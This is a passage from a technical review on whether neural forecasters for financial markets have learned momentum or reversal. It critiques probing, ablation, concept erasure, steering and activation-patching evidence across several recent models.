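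At most of the later stages, removing the probe's direction barely changed the forecasts. Those stages may spread information about volatility over several correlated directions, so the forecasts can still use the others. The model may therefore use volatility even where removing one direction has little effect.

They also replaced the model's final readout with one fitted to the frozen latent state. For models trained on squared error, this reduced the average absolute forecast error by 0.7% to 5.3% across the reported cases, but the effect on squared error was mixed. The latent state therefore contained information that the original readout had not fully used.

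In a control with 21-day volatility cycles, the same length as the input, the probe's R² was near zero without a learned vector identifying each asset and about 1 with it. The nearly perfect score came from the asset's identity, so it is not evidence that the model inferred volatility from returns.

### A slow and a fast signal

In *STOCK-JEPA*, Luo, Yi and colleagues (2026) planted two patterns in expected returns that are closer to what investors usually mean by momentum. Their model's latent representation has two parts, an anchor and a revision. The anchor comes from a simple regression that forecasts return and risk, and the revision is a correction that the model predicts from the last 126 days of data.

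Each simulated world has 256 assets and two hidden states. The slow state keeps 99% of its value each day, a half-life of 69 days, and the fast one keeps 80%, a half-life of three days. Every asset has its own exposures to the states. Both states create momentum, the slow one over months and the fast one over days, because an asset that gains from a state's current value tends to keep gaining while that state persists. The signals are small. The paper's equations imply that the slow state typically moves the expected 21-day return by about 1 percentage point, against unpredictable noise of about 8 points.

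The table gives the R², averaged over five worlds, of linear probes that predict the part of each asset's expected return that comes from each state.

| What the probe reads | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 66% | −2% |
| Revision | −3% | 49% |
| Anchor and revision | 62% | 55% |
| Ordinary JEPA | −43% | 46% |
| Network trained directly on returns | −38% | 42% |

The anchor holds the slow signal and the revision holds the fast one, although the model was given no labels for either. Luo and colleagues also probed the latent states for future noise, which no model could know, and every average score was below zero. This control would have detected a leak of future information into the latent states.

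The states were less hidden than in the other two studies because the inputs included each asset's exposures and noisy copies of both signals. Multiplying the noisy copy of the slow state by an asset's exposure would explain 80% of the slow part, and the noisy copy of the fast signal alone would explain about 65% of the fast part. Both figures are higher than the model's. The slow signal also reaches the anchor through a regression trained on later returns, so the anchor shows that the model preserved a signal that a supervised method had found.

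The ordinary JEPA's failure on the slow signal may come partly from the probe. Luo and colleagues fitted each probe on 252 days, less than four half-lives of the slow state. If that state is mostly positive during those days, a probe can fit well by learning each asset's exposure and treating the state as constant. Its predictions have the wrong sign when the state turns negative in the test period, which produces a negative R². Fitting the probe on a longer simulated history would show whether the slow state was missing from the JEPA's representation.

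The fast scores are weak evidence of which method is best. The revision's 49% has a standard deviation of 36 points across the five worlds, so its lead over the ordinary JEPA's 46% could easily be chance.

### What each design can test

| | Acero | Huang and Wang | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pattern | Traders who follow or oppose price moves | Volatility | Slow and fast parts of expected returns |
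| What the model sees | Order messages without senders | 21 past returns | Exposures and noisy copies of the signals |
| Training target | Next token | Next squared return | Representation of the next 21 days |
| Untrained baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence of use in the simulation | Indirect, from forecast loss | Removal of latent directions | None |

Acero's study has the best evidence that training created what the probe reads, because it hides the traders' identities and compares the probe with both an untrained network and summary statistics. Huang and Wang have the best evidence that a model uses what it has learned, but for volatility. Luo and colleagues plant momentum at two horizons, which would suit a test of whether a model confuses the two, but they give the model too much help for its scores to show that it discovered the pattern itself. Applying Huang and Wang's removals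 to Acero's momentum market would test both whether training created the momentum reading and whether the model uses it.

### From the simulator to a real market

A probe that works in a simulator will also produce a number for real data, even if that number is meaningless there. Acero applied the probe for the mix of traders to NASDAQ order messages for five stocks (Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Apple and Google) on one day, June 21, 2012. The estimated mix changed systematically over the trading day. Acero calls this an interpretation through the simulator's lens, "not a validated measurement".

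The forecasts on that data give the reading little support. A model trained on all four simulated markets predicted order prices well, with a loss of 1.29 nats against 1.59 for a table of that day's overall frequencies. On message types, which include whether an order is to buy or sell, its loss was 1.48 against 1.50. Even though the table used that day's frequencies and the model did not, a model that had learned how real traders respond to price moves should have a larger advantage in this field. Simulated training did help as a starting point, since fine-tuning on two of the stocks then gave better forecasts for the other three than training from scratch.

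*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of simulation-trained estimation, warns that when real data lack the structure of the simulations, an estimator's output may reflect its training distribution and the network's tendencies instead of a valid inference. The package can check whether real data, once compressed by the network, look typical of the compressed simulated data. The same check on Acero's latent states would show whether the NASDAQ messages fall within the range on which the probe was fitted.

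Chang (2026), in *Amortized Neural Filtering for Calibrated Posteriors in Statistical Arbitrage*, trains a model on simulated data to estimate how fast a spread reverts, where a spread is the accumulated part of a share's return that common factors don't explain. Before using the simulator, Chang checks whether a classifier can tell simulated spreads from real ones. The classifier easily recognised simulations with normally distributed shocks, and fat tails alone did not fix the problem. Only a version with changing volatility and asymmetric shocks passed the test in both of Chang's datasets.

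Mean reversion was hard to estimate even in simulations where the true pattern was known. Every practical method scored well below an ideal one that knew the true model, level and volatility, mainly because the practical methods had to estimate a spread's typical level and its speed of reversion from the same 60 days. On Korean shares, Chang compared forecasts with later outcomes. Forecasts from the conventional estimate exceeded outcomes by about 10 percentage points per holding period, and the simulation-trained methods cut that excess by a factor of roughly two to eight. Such a comparison can reveal a bad estimate, though it can't confirm that a spread was in a particular regime. Acero's estimated shares of traders have not been tested against outcomes in this way.

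Even when a simulator is realistic, fitting it to market data may not determine the mix of traders. In *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, Platt and Gebbie (2016) fitted a simulated order book 20 times to a week of one-minute prices for the mining company Anglo American. The runs ended with different parameters but similar fits. Platt and Gebbie conclude that such data can determine the parameters of the order book, but that those describing traders' behaviour remain problematic.

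Order messages contain more information than prices, so they should help distinguish between explanations. *Alleviating Non-identifiability* (Wang, Ren and Yang, 2024) shows that fitting a simulator to several features of the data, such as price and volume, reduces the number of parameter settings that fit equally well. But extra data can only narrow down the explanations that the simulator contains. Suppose a fund splits a large purchase into hundreds of small orders. It keeps buying while the price rises, even if it ignores the price. Acero's market has no such trader, so the probe may count the fund's orders as momentum trading. Adding order-splitting funds to the simulator, without refitting the probe, would show how large that error is.

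## Removing or changing parts of the model

A probe can show that a latent state contains past returns. To find out whether the forecast depends on them, researchers have to change the model and see how the forecast changes. They can retrain the model without one of its components, delete a direction from the latent state of a trained model, or push that state along a direction. Both retraining and deletion are called "ablation", although they test different things.

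| Test | What changes | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without a component | The design or the training loss, and then every weight | Can training reach the same score without the component? |
| Deleting a direction | The information in a trained model's state | Does this model's forecast depend on that information? |
| Pushing along a direction | The value of one quantity in a trained model's state | Does the forecast respond as the pattern predicts? |

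For example, suppose the two-number model's trend and volatility numbers are each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. A trend follower forecasts 0.05 times the trend number, while a volatility model forecasts −0.05 times the volatility number. Deleting the trend number makes the trend follower's forecast constant, and raising the trend number by 1 raises that forecast by 0.05. Neither change affects the volatility model's forecast.

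Retraining is harder to interpret. If we remove the trend number and retrain the trend follower, it can use volatility as a substitute. Its best forecast becomes −0.025 times the volatility number, which keeps a quarter of the variance of the old forecasts. The score falls only partly, by an amount that depends on how good the substitute is.

### Retraining ARTEMIS without its parts

In each ablation reported for ARTEMIS, Ray removed one or more parts of the model, retrained the reduced version on the synthetic crash data and compared the scores, mainly directional accuracy (the share of forecasts with the correct sign). The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

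| Version | Directional accuracy | Typical error (RMSE) | Rank IC | Share of common-sign forecasts that would explain the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ARTEMIS | 64.89% | 0.2666 | −0.059 | almost 100% |
| No stochastic differential equation | 64.59% | 0.0224 | −0.075 | 99% |
| No market-price-of-risk penalty | 56.82% | 0.0685 | −0.022 | 73% |
| No Feynman-Kac penalty (PDE loss) | 50.32% | 0.0723 | −0.047 | 51% |
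| Neither penalty | 41.77% | 0.0399 | 0.031 | 22% |
| No consistency loss | 37.54% | 0.1529 | −0.056 | 8% |
| Simple feed-forward network | 35.04% | 1.8491 | 0.009 | 0% |

The stochastic differential equation is the part that supposedly learned momentum followed by mean reversion. Removing it lowers directional accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about 15 of the 4,891 test windows, and cuts the error by a factor of 12. Ray describes this as a trade-off in which the equation makes forecasts less precise about the size of a move but more accurate about its direction. But 15 windows is a tiny gain, and a simpler reading is that forecasting on this dataset didn't require whatever the drift had learned. The retrained version may also have learned the same pattern in its encoder, so the result doesn't prove that the original drift was useless.

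The errors are large for every version. Ray also reports R², which compares the squared error with the variance of the target, so the target's spread can be calculated from the two figures. It is about 0.0096 in every row. A constant forecast could therefore have had an error of about 0.0096, less than half that of the best version and 1/28 that of full ARTEMIS. Ray describes the target as the logarithm of volatility, but a spread this small would mean that volatility varied by only about 1% during a crash, so price returns seem more likely.

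Some of Ray's text conflicts with this table. It says removing the consistency loss makes the error rise to 0.1529, but the full model's error is higher, at 0.2666. The caption of a training-loss plot says the full model has the lowest validation loss and that removing the equation or both penalties leaves the highest errors, but those two versions have the lowest errors in the table. Validation and test results can differ, but a complete reversal needs an explanation.

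The main model comparison also gives different results for ARTEMIS on the same dataset, with an error of 0.036 instead of 0.267 and a rank IC of +0.088 instead of −0.059. Only the directional accuracy is nearly the same, at 64.96%.

### A possible base-rate explanation

A variant of the Transformer in the main comparison and the simple network in the ablation table both have a directional accuracy of exactly 35.04% on the crash data. That score and the 64.96% for ARTEMIS add up to 100%. The two scores correspond to 1,714 and 3,177 test windows with correct signs, which add up to exactly 4,891.

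We would see this result if 3,177 targets had one sign, ARTEMIS always forecast that sign, and the other two models always forecast the opposite sign. This is only a possibility, because Ray doesn't report how many targets were positive. A table of forecast signs against actual signs would show whether it happened.

If the explanation is right, the benchmark for directional accuracy is 64.96%, not 50%, because a model can reach 64.96% by repeating the more common sign. A model that forecasts the common sign in a share p of windows, with no skill in choosing which windows, has an expected accuracy of

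0.6496p + 0.3504(1 − p)

The last column of the table gives the p that would produce each score. For example, a model that forecast the common sign about half the time would score 50.32%, as ARTEMIS did without the Feynman-Kac penalty. All 13 accuracies that Ray reports for this dataset lie between 35.04% and 64.96%, the range this formula allows, although a model with real skill could have scored above that range.

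Ray reports that ARTEMIS outperforms the best rival with p < 0.01 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and that all results come from five training runs. With five pairs of runs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, so the test must have used something else, perhaps individual forecasts. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate the significance. Even a significant lead over another model would not rule out a forecast that never changes sign.

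### Why a fall in accuracy cannot identify a pattern

Ray argues that the penalties are fundamental to the model's ability to predict direction, because accuracy falls to 50.32% without one of them and to 41.77% without both. Even if the base-rate explanation is wrong and these falls are real, they would show only that the penalties help training reach a better solution, not what that solution represents. A loss term acts only during training, and removing it can change every weight. Changing the learning rate can also lower accuracy, but that would not show that the learning rate represents momentum. The Feynman-Kac penalty allows both momentum and mean reversion, so an improvement from using it is not evidence for one over the other.

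A model that scores below 50% may still contain information about direction. Reversing every forecast would raise accuracy to 58.23% for the version without either penalty and to 62.46% for the version without the consistency loss. If the signs of the target were balanced, both versions would contain useful directional information but apply it with the sign reversed.

### Removing features from a trained forecaster

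Deleting part of a trained model avoids some of these problems because the other weights stay the same. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) does this with Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model with 710 million parameters. Mishra trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the network. Each autoencoder rewrites a latent state as 8,192 features, with at most 64 active at once. Mishra then set one feature to zero, converted the features back into a latent state, put that state into the model and measured how much worse its forecasts became. The test data were electricity transformer readings from a standard benchmark.

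The measure of damage is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better probabilistic forecasts. Mishra also removed features cumulatively to see how the damage grew.

| Encoder layer | Features tested | Median cost of removing one | Largest cost of removing one | CRPS as removals accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (early) | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 (middle) | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
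| 23 (final) | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

All 392 single removals made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters to the model. But the larger test suggests that most of the harm may come from inserting the autoencoder, which reproduces the original state imperfectly. Each of that test's 200 single removals worsened the forecasts by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, yet removing all 200 features together changed almost nothing. If the autoencoder is responsible, each single removal would include this error, even for a feature that does nothing, while the cumulative test would include it from the start. To check this, Mishra would need to insert the autoencoder without removing any features, a control the paper doesn't report.

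The error added by insertion is shared across features, so it can't explain why some features in the middle layer seem to matter so much more than others. But those results come from a smaller test, with 256 windows and four sampled forecasts for each. At the final layer, the small test found increases in error of up to 11.65, while the larger one found none above 2.44. If Mishra ranked the features the same way both times, the larger test included the same 64 features, so much of the variation in the small test must be noise. CRPS rose tenfold as more middle-layer features were removed, which is more convincing evidence that the model uses that layer.

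Mishra also labelled features by comparing their activity with known patterns in artificial series. The middle layer has 1,024 features for upward jumps in level, 220 for upward trends and 45 for seasonality. From these counts and the damage caused by removing some of the layer's features, Mishra infers that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes. But the paper doesn't break the damage down by label, so it doesn't show whether Chronos needs its trend features. The final layer has the highest share of labelled features, 59.8%, yet removing features there did no cumulative harm. Yıldırım also found, in a smaller forecaster, that readable features can have little effect on the output.

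### Erasing a concept from the latent state

Researchers who already have a pattern in mind can erase it from the latent state. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, fits a linear probe for the pattern, removes the probe's direction from the state, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe can predict the pattern. The rest of the model then runs on the reduced state. Removing the same number of random directions serves as a control. Elazar and colleagues applied this method to a language model and found that how accurately a probe predicted a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

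LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the same in one step. Let ŷ be the best linear prediction of the quantity y from the latent state h, and let c be the list of covariances between each latent number and y. The new state is

h′ = h − c (ŷ − ȳ) / Var(ŷ)

where ȳ is the average of y. Every latent number now has zero covariance with y, so no linear probe can do better than predicting the average. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the state least in mean squared distance.

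The choice of y matters, as in the example of the trend and volatility numbers. If the trend number is deleted, a probe can still predict the trend from the volatility number with an R² of 0.25. LEACE removes that trace too, by replacing the volatility number with volatility + 0.5 × trend, which is uncorrelated with the trend. But this changes the volatility model's forecasts by −0.025 times the trend, even though that model never used the trend number. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model follows trends.

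A better choice is to erase only the part of the trend that volatility can't predict, which is trend + 0.5 × volatility. LEACE then leaves the volatility number unchanged and replaces the trend number with −0.5 × volatility. The volatility model's forecasts don't change, while the trend follower's forecasts lose three quarters of their variance. This separates the two explanations that are hardest to tell apart in market data, provided the researcher has measured volatility well.

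LEACE guarantees only that linear probes cannot recover the erased quantity. A later nonlinear layer may still recover it, so the forecast could still depend on it.

### Compensation and damage

Deleting a direction may have no effect even if the model normally uses it, because a network can store the same quantity in several places, and other parts can take over when one is removed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that McGrath and colleagues found such backup behaviour in language models the same year. Duplicate storage or backup behaviour may also explain why removing one direction had so little effect at the later stages of Huang and Wang's volatility model. Erasing the quantity at every layer at once makes this kind of false negative less likely.

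The opposite error comes from putting the model into a state it has never been in. Suppose the volatility number, before rescaling, is always positive and a later layer divides by it. Setting the number to zero makes the forecast explode, but this shows only that the layer can't handle zero. Replacing the number with its average, or with its value on another day, keeps it within the normal range. Even then, the combination can be unrealistic, such as the trend from a crash with the volatility from a quiet week. For comparison, deleting a random part of the state of the same size shows how much damage any disturbance that large would do.

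### Steering the order-book model

Mohl and colleagues pushed the state of their order-book model along directions for buying pressure, traded volume and volatility. For buying pressure, they took the average state over the third of windows with the highest order-flow imbalance and subtracted the average over the third with the lowest. They added multiples of this difference to the state at the end of a window, in all 13 layers at once, and recorded the model's predictions for the next message. They kept the pushes between the 1st and 99th percentiles of real windows along the direction, which limits the damage from unrealistic states.

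| Direction | Expectation measured | From the lowest push to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Buying pressure | Probability that the next order is to buy | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Traded volume | Probability that the next message is an execution | 0.002 to 0.090 |
| Volatility | Range of likely next prices | Up to nine times as wide after a push towards turbulence |

The controls for every push were equally large pushes along one random direction and 30 directions calculated from shuffled labels. At every dose, the response to the real direction fell outside the range of responses to the 30 shuffled directions. This control mattered most for volatility, because large pushes along shuffled directions also widened the range of likely prices, probably by disturbing the model. A push towards calm narrowed that range, which a general disturbance would not do.

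The buying-pressure result is the closest of these to momentum. After a push towards past buying, the model predicts more buying, which matches continuation rather than reversal. But Mohl and colleagues pushed all the layers together, so the result doesn't show whether later layers use the strong order-flow signal in the third layer. The push may have worked mainly through a layer close to the output.

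The effects were weaker when the model generated 50 new messages from the altered state and a simulated exchange processed them. Pushing the state along the volume direction raised the median number of shares traded from 25 to 187, and pushing it the opposite way lowered the median to 1. Pushes along the volatility direction left volatility within the range produced by shuffled directions. Pushes towards selling produced more selling, but the price also stayed within its range for shuffled directions. These pushes had changed the model's prediction of the next order without producing a price trend.

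Shuffled labels also can't correct for quantities that normally move together. In the two-number example, if both numbers are normally distributed, subtracting the average state of low-trend days from that of high-trend days gives a direction that raises the trend number by 2.2 and lowers the volatility number by 1.1. Pushing along this direction raises the volatility model's forecast by 0.055 and the trend follower's by 0.109, so the volatility model looks like a weaker trend follower. With shuffled labels, the trend and volatility differences both average out to zero, so the false result passes the test. Comparing high-trend and low-trend days with the same volatility would remove the problem. For order flow, the equivalent would be matching windows by their recent price change, since prices tend to rise when buying pressure is high.

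### Steering trends in general-purpose forecasters

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) added trends to the output of Chronos and of MOMENT, a model that fills in missing parts of a series, by changing the models' latent states. They generated flat series and steadily rising ones, then subtracted the median latent state of the flat group from that of the rising group to get a trend direction. When they added this direction to the latent states for a flat series, the output sloped upwards. Adding half of it and half of a direction for regular waves produced a rising wave.

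The paper presents the trend results as plots of steered and unsteered output, without measuring the slope or testing steering in a random direction for comparison. The only count it reports is from heart recordings, where steering made a classifier label all 30 normal heartbeats as abnormal. A steering multiplier of 1 worked for MOMENT and about 0.1 for Chronos, and the paper warns that multipliers above 2 can produce meaningless output.

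Steering a single position in the series wasn't enough, so Wiliński and colleagues changed the states at every position in every layer. For MOMENT, with a multiplier of 1, this comes close to replacing the states for a flat series with those for a rising one, so it is no surprise that the output rises. Feeding the model a rising series would have shown much the same thing. The experiment confirms that the latent states control the slope of the output. But extending a straight line is different from learning momentum in returns, which they don't claim their models have done.

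A steering test is more informative if it includes a decision that shouldn't change. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, increased a language model's risk aversion either with written instructions or by strengthening one sparse-autoencoder feature. They then offered it two projects with identical risk, one worth more than the other, so risk aversion was irrelevant to the choice. The model kept choosing the better project at every strength of the feature, but switched to the worse one when the written instructions became strong enough. The instructions had also changed many unrelated features, some by about as much as risk aversion itself. A similar test of a supposed momentum direction would check whether pushing the model's internal state along it changes the return forecast but not the volatility forecast.

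### Dormant pathways

Some methods don't start from a probe or a difference in averages. They search for the direction that best produces the expected change in output when its value is copied from one input to another, a procedure known as activation patching. Makelov and colleagues object that such a search can create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A patch along a direction v of length 1 changes the state h for one input, using the state g for another:

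h(patched) = h + (v·g − v·h) v

Their example is a network that receives a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second hidden number plus the third. The output is x, which comes entirely from the third number. The first number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero.

An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1). Patching in an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two numbers, changes the state to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output that an input of 5 would give, yet the patch leaves the third number, which the network actually uses, unchanged. The size of the patch depends on the input through the disconnected first number, and the patch changes the output through the dormant second number.

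Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, a small language model, on a task that requires choosing between two names. They searched one layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but only by 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference (a reduction of −8%), so the layer as a whole wasn't passing on the order of the names. Patching a direction in the model's main information stream had a much larger effect, reducing the preference by 140.7%, or 127.5% after the same removal.

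Disconnected directions are common. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the GPT-2 layer have no direct effect on what follows. In ARTEMIS, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the final state, so the state can change in 63 of 64 independent directions without changing the forecast.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks really distribute information, and argue that the GPT-2 evidence is weak because the patch flipped only 4.2% of the model's choices. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. Several components often contribute to the same choice, they noted, so one can matter without flipping the choice alone.

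Wu and colleagues also show that the test for illusions can reject a genuine direction. In the example network, they take the third hidden number, remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output and find that only 20% of the effect remains. But they don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires. If we do, the full effect returns. It also returns for the misleading direction, because both directions reduce to the same line. The test therefore can't separate the two in this network, whether or not we rescale. Makelov and colleagues point out that the labels "genuine" and "misleading" in their example depend on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation makes the misleading direction the genuine one. Patching the whole layer, as they did in GPT-2, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on coordinates.

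### Maps that can find any algorithm

A more general objection concerns causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a simple algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "compute the past month's return, then forecast more of the same", and looks for a map that locates its intermediate step, here the past month's return, in the latent state. If swapping the value at that location between two inputs always changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts, the network counts as implementing it.

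*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, this test is trivial if the map can take any form, because any network can then be mapped to any algorithm. A sufficiently flexible map can itself carry out the algorithm's computation, so a network that forecasts reversals could pass as an implementation of momentum.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, because networks seem to store most concepts as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have them. In the paper's account, the claim that a network implements an algorithm includes a choice of which interventions may count as evidence. A researcher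 would therefore have to justify that choice for a market model rather than carry it over from language models.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear search can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Both can be active on ordinary data, unlike the dormant number in the earlier example. In their thought experiment, a language model seems to use a noun's gender to choose between "is" and "are". They found such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and conclude that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient.

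This can make the volatility model look like a trend follower. For example, two days might have the same volatility number but trend numbers of 0 and 1. Patching the second day into the first along the direction (1, −1)/√2 raises the trend number by 0.5 and lowers the volatility number by 0.5. The forecast then rises by 0.025, as it would in a trend follower of half the usual strength, even though the model does not use the trend number.

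Patching the trend number alone would expose the error, since the forecast wouldn't change. But real networks rarely separate trend and volatility so neatly, and a researcher may not know which directions to test. Changing the input instead of the latent state avoids the need to choose directions. Given two price histories with the same volatility but different past returns, the volatility model makes the same forecast for both, while the trend follower makes different forecasts.

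## Whether the forecasts behave as the pattern predicts

If a model uses momentum, its forecast should rise when the relevant past return rises and everything else stays the same. If it uses reversal, its forecast should fall.

### How a forecast responds to each past return

Let f be the forecast for the next day and r(t−k) the return k days before the latest one. The lag response is the change in the forecast per unit change in that return:

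β(k) = ∂f / ∂r(t−k)

Researchers can measure how a neural network's forecast responds to a past return by raising that return by a small amount δ, lowering it by δ from its original value, and dividing the difference between the two forecasts by 2δ. They also have to recalculate every input that depends on that return, such as a moving average. Otherwise the model receives a history that could never occur.

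In the two-number model, the trend number is 0.1 times the sum of past returns, with the return from k days ago weighted by 0.9^k, and the forecast is 0.05 times the trend number. The lag response is therefore 0.005 × 0.9^k. A 1% rise today adds 0.005 percentage points to the forecast, and a 1% rise ten days ago adds 0.0017.

| What the forecast uses | Expected lag response |
|---|---|
| The trend number, with a positive weight | Positive, fading at longer lags |
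| Reversal over one week | Negative for the last five trading days, then zero |
| Reversion of the price to a fixed level | Equally negative at every lag |
| Momentum over 12 months, skipping the latest month | Zero for about 21 trading days, then positive for up to a year |
| The volatility number, with a negative weight | Opposite in sign to that day's return |

If a price reverts to a fixed level, the forecast doesn't depend on when a past rise happened. For the same starting price, a 1% rise on any day leaves today's price 1% higher. With a pull of 0.1 per day, this lowers the forecast of the next day's return by about 0.1 percentage points.

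The volatility model is the most likely to be mistaken for a trend follower. Its responses to increases in past returns roughly cancel over a history with as many rises as falls. But in a crash most returns are negative, and making a fall smaller lowers volatility and raises the forecast, so the average response is positive, like a trend follower's. Reversing the sign of every return in the window distinguishes the two models, because the trend follower's forecast changes sign while volatility, and therefore the volatility model's forecast, stays the same.

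An average response can also hide a nonlinear pattern. In Safari and Schmidhuber's equation, a + bφ + cφ³, the effect of a trend changes sign at a strength φ of about 1.4. The slope, b + 3cφ², changes sign earlier, at 1.4/√3, or about 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1.4, a model that had learned this equation perfectly would still forecast that an upward trend will continue, but would lower that forecast as the trend strengthened. Researchers testing for this pattern need to plot the response against the strength of the trend.

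A model that has learned cross-sectional momentum should respond to a share's past return relative to those of other shares. Raising one share's past return should move that share up the model's ranking, but raising every share's past return by the same amount should leave the ranking unchanged.

### Past returns of the shares a network picked

A simpler approach is to look at the past returns of the shares a model picks. Fischer and Krauss did this in 2018 with an LSTM, a network that updates an internal memory one day at a time, and found short-term reversal. Döbelt (2026) extended their work to 2024 in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, training a new network for each of 27 test years on the three preceding years. Each network takes a share's last 60 daily returns and its sector, and estimates the probability that the share will beat the median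 S&P 500 share the next day. A simulated portfolio buys the ten shares with the highest probability and sells short the ten with the lowest.

On each of roughly the five days before the model chose its trades, the shares it bought had fallen on average. The shares it sold short had risen much more than the average share. Unlike the drift profile of ARTEMIS, the plot of these past returns has a sign and is in units of return, so it could have contradicted the claim of reversal.

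In a simple case, it even has the same shape as the lag response. Suppose the forecast is a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed returns with standard deviation σ. If the chosen shares' forecasts are on average s standard deviations above the mean, their average past return at lag k is

s σ β(k) / √(Σ β(j)²)

However, the profile generally can't rule out another cause that is correlated with past returns. Suppose that the past week's return and volatility have a correlation of −0.5 across 500 shares, and that both are normally distributed. If a model buys the ten most volatile shares, their volatility will average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and their past week's return about 1.2 standard deviations below it. The past week's return of the ten least volatile shares will be equally far above the mean. The profile will therefore show reversal even though the model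 responds only to volatility.

Döbelt's network received no news or trading volumes, so any rival explanation has to involve the 60 returns or the sector. Shares that have just risen sharply are usually volatile too, so a simple preference for volatile shares is unlikely to explain the short positions. Measuring the lag response would be a more direct test. Döbelt has published the fitted networks, so anyone could change a share's last five returns and see whether its probability moves in the opposite direction.

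### A sector constant that resembles momentum

Döbelt's network also learns a constant for each sector that pushes all of the sector's shares towards the bought or the sold side. These constants correlate with the sectors' median returns during the training years, at 0.97 for the 2007 model and 0.86 for the 2003 model. Döbelt interprets them as implicit industry momentum, the tendency of industries that have recently done well to keep doing well.

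But the constants stay fixed throughout the test year, so they don't depend on any of the 60 returns in the window. Past sector returns change the constants only at the yearly retraining, and the trained network retains only which sectors did best. This is close to the rule of buying assets with positive historical average returns, which Huang, Li and colleagues compared with time-series momentum.

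The constants were also unreliable predictors of the next year's returns. In 2007, the energy sector had the highest constant and the highest return, 37%, and the correlation between constants and annual returns across sectors was 0.67. In 2003, the correlation was −0.91, and technology had the highest return, 54%, despite having the lowest constant. The correlation averaged only 0.076 over the 27 test years. If constants and returns were unrelated, the correlation across ten sectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, and its average over 27 independent years would have a standard error of about 0.06. The observed average is therefore barely more than one standard error above zero.

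The constants affect the results. The sector network's advantage over a version without sectors was larger in years when the constants matched later returns (a correlation of 0.38 for accuracy and 0.40 for the Sharpe ratio). So the network encodes past sector performance and uses it, but there is little evidence that this performance persisted.

### Testing for more than reversal

A model whose picks show reversal may also have learned something else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *When Price Charts Rhyme*. For each US share, their model draws the last 20 trading days as a chart, finds the 1,000 most similar charts in its historical library, and uses their average return over the following five days as its forecast. The similarity measure comes from an image model that the researchers fine-tuned on data from 1993 to 1999 to place charts with similar later returns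 close together.

From 2001 to 2025, buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and selling the tenth with the lowest earned 85% a year before trading costs, much of it from shares in small companies. The returns again look like reversal, because the portfolio would have lost 5.4% in the week before it was formed, but it gained 2.6% over the next 20 trading days.

A regression on standard factors, including momentum and short-term reversal, left 81 of the 85 percentage points unexplained. Chen, Liu and colleagues also divided shares into groups by the signs of their returns over the past 250 and 20 days. Within these groups, the 20% of shares with the highest forecasts beat the 20% with the lowest by 43% to 81% a year. The forecasts therefore carry information beyond whether a share has recently risen or fallen.

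The forecasts could still depend on how much a share has risen or fallen. Suppose a forecast is minus the past 20-day return, and these returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among shares that have risen, this forecast still separates small gains from large ones. The gap in past returns between the top and bottom fifths is 1.63 standard deviations, compared with 2.80 among all shares. An ordinary reversal rule would therefore keep about 58% of its spread among the risers, and the same among the fallers. A stricter test would sort shares into many narrow bands by past return. For this model, the bands should also cover returns over the past week, because the shares it buys tend to have fallen in that time.

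Chen, Liu and colleagues also altered the charts of the shares to be forecast, either flipping them from left to right or rotating them by 180 degrees. Both changes reverse the order of the days, but flipping also turns every rise into a fall, while rotation keeps rises as rises. If the forecast depended only on the total 20-day return, rotation would leave the profits intact and flipping would turn them into losses of similar size. Instead, the Sharpe ratio fell from 6.37 to −0.07 after rotation and to −0.45 after flipping.

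This rules out a simple dependence on the 20-day total. But a forecast based on reversal over the last few days would also fail under both changes, because each one replaces the returns from those days with returns from about three weeks earlier. The altered charts may also look unlike anything in the library, since rotation moves the volume bars to the top.

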